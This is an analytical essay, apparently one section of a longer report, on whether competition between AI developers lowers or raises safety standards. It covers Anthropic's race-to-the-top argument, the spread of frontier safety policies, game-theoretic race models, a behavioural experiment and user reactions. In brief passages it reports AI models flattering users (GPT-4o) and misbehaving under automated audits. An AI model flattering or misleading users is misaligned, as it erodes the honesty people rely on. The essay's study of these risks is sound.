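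A firm that learns from evidence should tighten its rules when it finds harm, even if a rival stays loose, because the evidence is the same either way. It should also be selective, dropping rules like the cap on GPT-3's output and keeping those that work. Kapoor and colleagues had already found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people in 2024, which suggests where to look first. If firms relax their rules after every uneventful release but won't restore them until their rivals do, they are in a ratchet, even if each relaxation seemed reasonable at the time.

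Developers may learn from the misuse of an open-weight model too late to prevent more of it. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the image models already in circulation, no matter how good the safeguards on later models became.

Rare disasters are even harder to learn about this way. If each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 releases without one.

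## The view that competition can also raise standards

Companies copy one another's precautions as well as their shortcuts. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. If competition could only lower standards, the policy would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and its rivals would not have followed.

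Anthropic calls this kind of competition a race to the top. The argument assumes only that rivals mind looking worse than Anthropic to people who matter to them, such as regulators, customers or researchers they want to hire, even if they don't care about safety for its own sake.

### Anthropic's argument

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need powerful models to work on, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some methods of controlling them work only on large models. It also warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. That put it in an awkward position, since even a cautious company adds to the competition by building a leading model.

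Anthropic's proposed way out of the ratchet is a "race to the top". In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) summarizes chief executive Dario Amodei's case more bluntly than the company does: Anthropic should build the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious laboratory sets the norms.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would use its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as a prototype. The policy requires Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passes a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone create a biological weapon. Under the original version, Anthropic would pause training if the safeguards weren't ready, so anyone at the company who wanted the next model had a reason to finish the safety work. In the 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company hoped that if the other leading laboratories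 adopted the same system, their rivalry would become a competition to solve safety problems.

Amodei has also argued that a company that stays competitive while behaving safely does better with regulators, recruits and sometimes customers, which gives its rivals an incentive to follow. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, he said he hoped governments would turn the best elements of the companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes.

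Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains why that might work. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led Anthropic's revision of its own, though he writes in a personal capacity. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about which precautions are feasible without slowing the industry down, so they can require something developers already do much more easily than something nobody has tried. An early adopter shows that a precaution is practical, and its rivals can no longer claim that it can't be done.

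Anthropic's best example is the set of filters it activated in May 2025 as part of its safeguards against people with fairly modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These filters, called classifiers, are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky says the work involved much of the company. Staff had to build the classifiers into the running systems, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose innocent requests the classifiers blocked, and get the partners who serve Anthropic's models to run them too. He believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort.

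Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. That is better evidence of a race to the top than another published policy would be, because a company can publish a policy without changing how its models work.

### How safety policies spread

The policies themselves are easier to date than the safeguards:

| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
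| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul commitments, promising to publish such policies | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework | 17 |

Anthropic counts this as a success and writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". Eight months is longer than "a few" usually means, but the companies moved in roughly the order that competition would produce. OpenAI and Google, which sold the products most like Anthropic's, moved before Meta, which gave its models away as open weights.

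The order fits other explanations too. Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies that heard the same pitch could have written similar policies without imitating one another.

Governments were also pressing companies to publish these policies. The UK summit took place between the publication of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the summit in Seoul. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Meta, promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its policy that month, which looks much more like meeting a deadline than responding to a competitor. Dubach makes the general point in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel.

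Competition may well explain OpenAI's policy, but the Seoul deadline better explains Meta's. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since governments asked for a kind of document that a few companies had already written.

There is less sign that customers drove the copying. On its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic claims that the market agrees with it about the importance of safe and reliable systems. About reliability, it is probably right. Someone who uses a model at work will notice if it lies or flatters, and can switch to another. The American think tank AEI, in *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment*, cites tests by an automated auditing tool called Petri, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI misbehaved less over the course of 2025. (xAI was the exception.)

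A filter against biological weapons does little for the customers who pay for it, and it occasionally interferes with their work. Most of the people it protects aren't customers. The market therefore gives companies much less reason to copy this kind of precaution than one that benefits their customers.

### Steven Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks it would be a mistake to rely on a race to the top. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". Even if one laboratory behaves responsibly, he argued, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster.

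Adler accepts that competition produces some improvements, because customers get upset with models they can't trust and companies hurry to fix them. But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that everyone acts safely. He uses the term "adoption problem" for the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. His main evidence is that Meta took 17 months to adopt its policy. It released its Llama 3 models as open weights during that time, so the policy came too late to affect them.

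The gap between companies was still wide in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic led five of the six categories. OpenAI took the lead in the sixth, risk assessment, by running a broader set of tests and working with a range of outside testers. This is the kind of competition Anthropic had hoped to start. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but one of those two places came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the top European developer, came last, even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

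How much one careless company matters depends on how careless it is. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

Now suppose that four of them adopt a precaution that cuts their own risk to 0.2 percent, while the fifth ignores it. The total falls to

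1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.98) ≈ 2.8 percent

The race to the top has removed most of the danger, although the other four companies cannot bring the total risk below the fifth company's 2 percent. If the fifth company's risk had been 10 percent all along, the same precaution would have lowered the total only from about 17 percent to 10.7 percent. The least careful company therefore sets a minimum for the total risk but does not determine it alone.

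Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company never promised more than this. Adler credits it for not claiming that a race to the top would be enough, though part of his complaint is that it has no equally catchy phrase for the need for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Amodei was championing regulation alongside the race to the top. Karnofsky goes further and writes that voluntary policies alone can't make the risk from AI very low.

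Both sides therefore want laws that bind the companies that lag behind, and the race to the top has helped to produce some. Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. Developers covered by these laws have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so they can't stop doing so just because a rival has. A voluntary practice has become a legal duty, which may be the strongest evidence for Anthropic's view.

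The duty is limited, however. Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that legislators let the companies decide what their policies contain and do the checking themselves. Williams and Freund add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

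Cost also limits the race to the top. Anthropic could afford its classifiers on its own. But protecting a model's weights from the most capable state-backed hackers is "currently not possible", according to a report from the research institute RAND that Anthropic cites, and would probably require government help. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

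Karnofsky also rejects Hassabis's description of a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies won't follow an example that is expensive to copy, even if everyone else promises to.

The 2026 revision added a kind of competitor clause in reverse. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the costs are comparable. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. The promise doesn't cover costlier precautions, but these can still spread, as restricted access seems to have done in 2026.

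### How software security improved

Standards in software security have risen over several decades. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how the field came to reject the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. A century later, companies still often responded to reports of security flaws with legal threats or attacks on the researchers' reputations.

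In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers shared the flaws they found through email lists and online magazines. The field gradually settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after a delay, so the company has time to fix the flaw. Many companies now pay outsiders for such reports. Some hire independent auditors and commit in advance to publishing the auditors' findings.

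Costly failures also changed Microsoft's priorities. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through computers running its software. The following January, Bill Gates told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

This history is evidence that an industry can give up a bad habit, but it is weaker evidence for a race to the top. Hall and colleagues give most of the credit to researchers who built up shared norms, with help from public bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, which invites experts to attack proposed encryption methods before it adopts one. Users mostly can't judge how secure a product is and don't seem to demand openness about its security, so companies have little incentive to be open about it. Hall and colleagues therefore think regulation could bring significant benefits.

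The paper describes AI as going through the same early troubles that software did. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. The paper is more about openness than testing before release, so it is only a partial guide to release norms. Software companies also had decades to learn from failures they could usually patch.

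### Where the three views disagree

The three views disagree on four questions of fact: whether holding back hurts a company in the market, whether its rivals would have released anyway, whether standards settle at the level of the least strict rival, and what has caused standards to recover where they have. On the last question, the pessimists would expect to find a law or the threat of one, defenders of early release would look for new evidence of harm, and Anthropic would hope to find a competitor's good example.

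## Whether a firm that holds back alone loses: models, experiments and user behaviour

How much a company loses by keeping a strict standard depends on what its rivals do next. It has to guess their response while they guess what it will do. Economists call this a game. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied this thinking to AI safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that companies might have to cooperate to solve the problem.

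### Two games, one number apart

Suppose two firms each have a finished model. Each can hold it back for more testing or ship it now. The tables show what each firm gets, in arbitrary units, with A's payoff first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might be:

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A ships | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by shipping, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 4, and if B ships, A gets 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both ship and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Restraint was never stable in this game, so if the two firms were once holding back, something outside the table, such as a law, must have kept them from shipping.

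An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs only in the payoff for shipping alone, which is 3. Perhaps customers distrust a rushed product, or the first firm to ship would take all the blame for an accident.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A ships | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each firm does best by doing whatever the other does, so both holding back and both shipping are stable outcomes. If both are holding back, a firm that ships alone cuts its payoff from 4 to 3, and if both are shipping, a firm that holds back alone cuts its payoff from 2 to 0.

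That makes a ratchet possible. If a burst of public excitement adds 2 units to the reward for shipping alone, for one quarter only, both firms ship. When the excitement fades, the payoffs return to those in the table, but both firms keep shipping because neither gains by going back on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firms also keep shipping, but only because shipping still has the higher payoff whatever the other firm does.

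From outside, the two games look the same: a firm releases something, its rival follows, and the standard stays low.

Firms in an assurance game have to guess what their rivals will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. Holding is then worth 4*p* to A on average. Shipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Holding is better when

4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3

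So A holds back only if it is more than about 67 percent sure that B will too, even though both firms would be better off if they both held back.

A penalty *f* on shipping, which could be a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of reputation, lowers this threshold to

(2 − *f*) / 3

With a penalty of half a unit, A needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back. With a penalty of 1, it needs to be 33 percent sure, and a penalty of 2 brings the threshold to zero. A modest penalty can therefore change what firms do without making shipping unprofitable, because each firm will hold back even when it is less sure that the other will. Once both firms are holding back, they would continue even if the penalty lapsed. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is stable only if the penalty exceeds 1 and stays in force.

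A firm's public statements can affect whether rivals expect it to hold back. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defending the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause. He said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. He may be right about the rivals, but one that hears this has less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back, and so less reason to hold back itself.

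Companies also release models repeatedly, which can give them a reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm holds back for as long as the other does, then ships in every round after the first breach. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 1 unit once and loses 2 in every later round, so it will hold back if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if firms can see a breach and expect to be around for the later rounds. It fails if a firm thinks the next model will decide the whole contest, because that firm sees no later rounds to lose.

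### How large the danger has to be

Whether AI developers face the first table or the second depends partly on how dangerous they think shipping is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, works this out for a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If nobody builds it, nothing changes, and everyone gets 0. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability *d* that it kills or disempowers everyone, at a cost *D*. Otherwise the builder wins a prize *W*. Building alone is then worth

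(1 − *d*) × *W* − *d* × *D*

If this is negative, a side that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. That happens when *d* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). The risk has to exceed 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because it tests whether a side would build while its rival was pausing, when it can't lose. The fear that "they" will get there first is a good reason to race against a rival who is racing, but it doesn't show that an agreement would fail. The post concludes that the hard part is verification and assurance.

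One reader replied that the people in charge may value winning far more than this assumes. Someone who thinks superintelligence could save them from ageing and death has much to gain from building it quickly, which raises the threshold.

A larger problem is that the post's argument depends on the builder dying along with everyone else, and most of the standards AI companies loosen have nothing to do with extinction. A company that relaxes its rules on pictures of real people suffers little of the harm done to those people, so its *D* is small and the game is probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If so, a law that made the company pay for that harm could raise the standard again, but the standard would fall if the law were repealed. The case for a true assurance game is strongest for the gravest dangers, because those threaten the developers too.

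### A race to the bottom with a way back up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

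A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The two effects balance at

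*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they choose complete safety and the danger disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues call the way teams get there a "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team repeatedly reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. But their formula gives only one level of safety for each combination of enmity, capability and number of teams, so safety would rise again if the teams became less hostile. This process is a race to the bottom, but it would fail the four-part test for a ratchet.

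They also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. For two fully hostile teams with *µ* at 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. In the last case, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. By this result, the benchmark scores that AI companies publish with almost every release could make the race more dangerous. But Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. Developers who learn that they are far apart in capability may compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead settles the outcome.

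### When the most reckless developer sets the level

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a model that behaves more like a ratchet. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger and more likely to win the market, but beyond an unknown level they cause a catastrophe that hits every developer. Only the loosest developer's choice determines whether that happens.

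If one rival has already dropped all its restrictions, a developer that keeps its own lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it drops them too. An outcome in which no developer has any restrictions is therefore always stable. A safer outcome may also be stable if even the developer most eager to win thinks that loosening its restrictions further isn't worth the risk. In either case, all the developers end up with the same level of restriction, and the most eager one determines which levels are possible.

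In the earlier example, four of the five developers stayed careful although the fifth did not. In Polborn's model, those four would stop being careful.

Polborn also gives some grounds for hope. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that in games of this kind, the best stable outcome is a natural one for players to settle on. Polborn also finds that only the safest stable outcome survives if developers choose one after another and can see each choice.

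Even that outcome can be dangerous. In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If a better product gives a moderate advantage in the market (a value of 3 on his scale), two developers settle on a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If a slightly better product takes most of the market (a value of 30), they settle on 42 percent. With five developers, the two figures fall to about 4.5 and 32 percent, because a developer that slightly loosens its safeguards is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

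### Why a promise to slow down can slow rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, though Polborn worked on both papers. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the winner arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the older model, restrictions have no direct cost. Whether more competitors make a race safer seems to depend on assumptions like this, so neither result is a good basis for breaking up AI companies or merging them.

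The newer paper also finds that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only until the market passes a critical size. Beyond that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In this model, if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and the whole group can end up better off. This is probably partly because much of what a firm spends on speed is meant to stop rivals from beating it.

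A made-up example, not from the paper, illustrates this. It assumes that a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of total spending on speed. If two firms spend 2 units each, a third unit raises one firm's chance from 50 to 60 percent. If the rival instead commits to spending only 1, a third unit raises the first firm's chance from 67 to 75 percent. The first firm then has two reasons to move money from speed to safety. The third unit adds about 8 percentage points instead of 10, and because the firm is more likely to win, it has more to lose from an unsafe victory.

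The promise has to be credible because a firm could gain by making it, waiting for its rivals to slow down and then quietly speeding up. A public statement won't do much to convince rivals if the firm can revise it next quarter.

Karnofsky's doubts about how rivals would respond to a pause also apply here. Anthropic's experience gives little sign that rivals slow down when one company promises to. But Anthropic never paused, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond if it did.

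Bueno de Mesquita also argues that executives who call for regulation while investing billions in the race needn't be hypocrites or altruists. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so asking for one can simply be good business. That would explain Hassabis's support for a standards body at least as well as public spirit does.

### How a small head start shortens development

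In Qi's model, two firms develop AI systems that get better and safer with time, and whichever firm releases first takes more than half the market. Each wants to release slightly before the other, so both release too early. The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer-reviewed, but its worked example shows how strong this pressure can be.

Suppose that each year of work closes about 63 percent of the gap between a model's current quality and perfection, and that firms discount future income at 10 percent a year. Under Qi's formulas, a developer with no competitor would release after about 2.4 years. If two developers compete and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, that release comes after about 0.7 years. Even with a 55 percent share, it comes after just over one year.

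Qi's model has only one symmetric equilibrium, so firms would release later if the advantage of going first disappeared. Voluntary promises to wait can also hold, as long as each firm can see whether the other is keeping its promise.

Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period does worse than doing nothing, assuming that developers have to stop improving a model once they announce it. If a regulator makes them wait 30 days, they announce 30 days earlier and release on the same date as before, with a model they have spent 30 fewer days improving. A minimum standard that every model must meet avoids this problem. The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers can't improve a model after announcing it. If they could use the testing period in Hassabis's proposal to fix what the testers find, the delay wouldn't be wasted.

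### When it pays to let a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is unusual in allowing a firm to gain by waiting. In its two-period model, a firm can release its AI system in the first period, which reveals whether the system is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Private tests miss some unsafe systems but never fail a safe one. A firm that has released an unsafe system can withdraw it after the first period. The firms' systems resemble each other, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe.

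Choi and colleagues start with a single firm. Suppose a safe model earns 1 unit of profit per period, an unsafe one costs the firm 9 in liability, tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models, and the firm cares equally about both periods. By their formulas, the firm releases at once if the chance that its model is unsafe is below about 12 percent. It tests first if the chance is between 12 and 36 percent, and never releases the model if the chance is higher.

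A second firm adds the fear of being late. Suppose that tests are perfect, so releasing early teaches the firms nothing they couldn't learn by waiting. Each model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two risks have a correlation of 0.5. A safe model with no competitor earns 100 per period, an unsafe release costs 1,000, and whoever goes first keeps 60 percent of a shared market. Working through the set-up gives these expected payoffs for one firm:

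- If both wait, it gets about 47.
- If it alone releases early, it gets about 46.
- If both release early, it gets about 42.
- If it waits while the other releases early, it gets about 39.

This is an assurance game. Each firm prefers to wait if the other waits and to release if the other releases, and both are better off if both wait. A firm will wait only if it is at least about 71 percent sure that its rival will too, close to the two-thirds in the simpler table. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out (FOMO). They find that it substantially widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

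When tests are poor and firms' models are very similar, the incentive to release first can reverse, and a firm that holds back alone then doesn't lose. A rival's launch becomes the best available test, at the rival's expense. Each firm would like the other to go first, and sometimes neither does, even when both would profit from releasing.

This result depends on a firm being able to withdraw a dangerous model before it does more harm, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models. The result is also more likely to hold if the harm shows up quickly, because a rival learns little from a launch whose consequences take years to appear.

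### An experiment with 338 people

All these models assume that firms work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a simple race. Of the 471 people they recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

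Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

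A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings to a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. So in the riskier groups, both players had a lot to gain if they both chose Safe. But against a player who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize.

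The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than people facing 60 percent. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Nor did people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the tables are consistent with one another.)

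In analyses that the researchers decided on afterwards, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent.

That figure isn't very stable. When the analysis lets the effect vary with the player's own last choice and position in the race, the odds are 1.9 times as high for someone who has just chosen Safe. In a different model, which allows for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the figure is 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying may therefore be due to both players in some pairs choosing Unsafe often throughout.

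The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. Being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, people who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people become reckless when their opponent is, but little to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

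A real company that fell behind didn't clearly behave that way either. Qi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products. This shows that OpenAI hurried to catch up, but not that it cut its safety work to do so.

Fernández Domingos and Han built their own model to explain the results, with four types of player. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move, one beginning with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two copiers who begin with Safe stay Safe for the whole race. Two who begin with Unsafe stay Unsafe, as in a ratchet, though each is only following the other. At the highest level of risk, the model favours copiers who begin with Safe, and at the middle level it favours those who begin with Unsafe.

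The experiment didn't test whether such a pattern persists after its cause is gone, because the reward for winning stayed the same throughout. A follow-up could cancel the 100-unit prize halfway through and see whether pairs went back to Safe. It could also make a setback hurt both players, as a serious AI accident might. People recruited online to play for small sums may not behave like AI company executives, who have boards, lawyers and reputations to think about.

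### What users reward and what they resent

The best-known sign that customers reward restraint is that the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026. Axios reported the rise within days of the refusal, so the dispute plausibly caused it. But the chart ranks apps by new installations, so it doesn't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. A week of national news coverage could also have increased downloads, whatever people thought of the refusal.

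The refusal also left Claude unchanged for ordinary users. So the episode may show that people like a company that takes a stand, but it is weak evidence of whether they would put up with a stricter product. The Defense Department, the customer that did face the restriction, went as far as labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in August 2025 is better evidence about what happens when a company changes a product people already use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The complaints probably caused the reversal, since they came first and little else had changed in so short a time.

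That still doesn't show that users punish companies for making models safer. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering people, so replacing it had some safety benefit, but users had also lost a familiar product without warning, which people complain about with any software. Complaints also come from the users who care most, and OpenAI reversed its decision too quickly for anyone to find out how many would have left. Users were comparing the replacement with OpenAI's own earlier model, so this floor didn't depend on a rival.

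Two other products became stricter and stayed on the market long enough for users to react. OpenAI gave copyright holders more control over its video app Sora soon after launching it in the autumn of 2025. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them that November. Comparing total usage before and after each change could easily mislead.

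Part of any fall in Character.AI's usage would come directly from excluding minors. If minors made up a tenth of users and usage fell by 12 percent, at most about 2 points of the fall could come from adults leaving. Sora was new and fashionable when its rules changed, and new apps often lose users once the novelty wears off. A convincing study would compare Character.AI's adult users with those of a similar service that kept its rules, or compare Sora users who had been making videos of copyrighted characters with those who hadn't. It would also need to find out where the people who left had gone, because the stricter company lost out by holding back alone if they moved to a laxer competitor, but not if they simply lost interest in making videos.

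## Whether ChatGPT's launch changed what rivals released or only when

People who think AI companies are in a race often date it from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Google, which had declined for years to release a chatbot, opened one less than four months later. This looks like the start of a ratchet, unless the several companies that already had similar systems were about to release them anyway. In that case, ChatGPT's launch changed only when they released them.

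### What developers held back before ChatGPT

OpenAI itself did much to start the practice of holding language models back. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow more time for testing and for society to adapt.

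Other developers copied the precaution. OpenAI said that by August 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 couldn't keep the technology scarce for long. The company had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that the field had no standard time frame for such delays.

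Google was stricter with chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report republished by Communications Today. Its next chatbot, LaMDA, became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient. That August, Google began letting small groups try a few limited demonstrations of it. Grant and Metz judged in a December 2022 New York Times article that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT.

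They also reported that Google had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Google might therefore have held LaMDA back even if the model had been safe.

Meta's Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, is weaker evidence of a norm. Meta released a public demonstration on 15 November 2022 and took it down on its third day, after users showed that it produced convincing nonsense. Meta had been willing to release the model and withdrew the demonstration only because of the outcry. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica invented things less often than other models did, but that people had expected a finished product.

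ChatGPT had the same weakness when it appeared two weeks later, and the public loved it.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

Before ChatGPT's launch, Google and Anthropic each had a capable general-purpose chatbot that they didn't yet offer to the public, but there was no industry-wide norm against public chatbots. Developers could already sign up to use GPT-3 without joining a waiting list. Meta had opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI had opened its own service in September.

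### From "code red" to Bard

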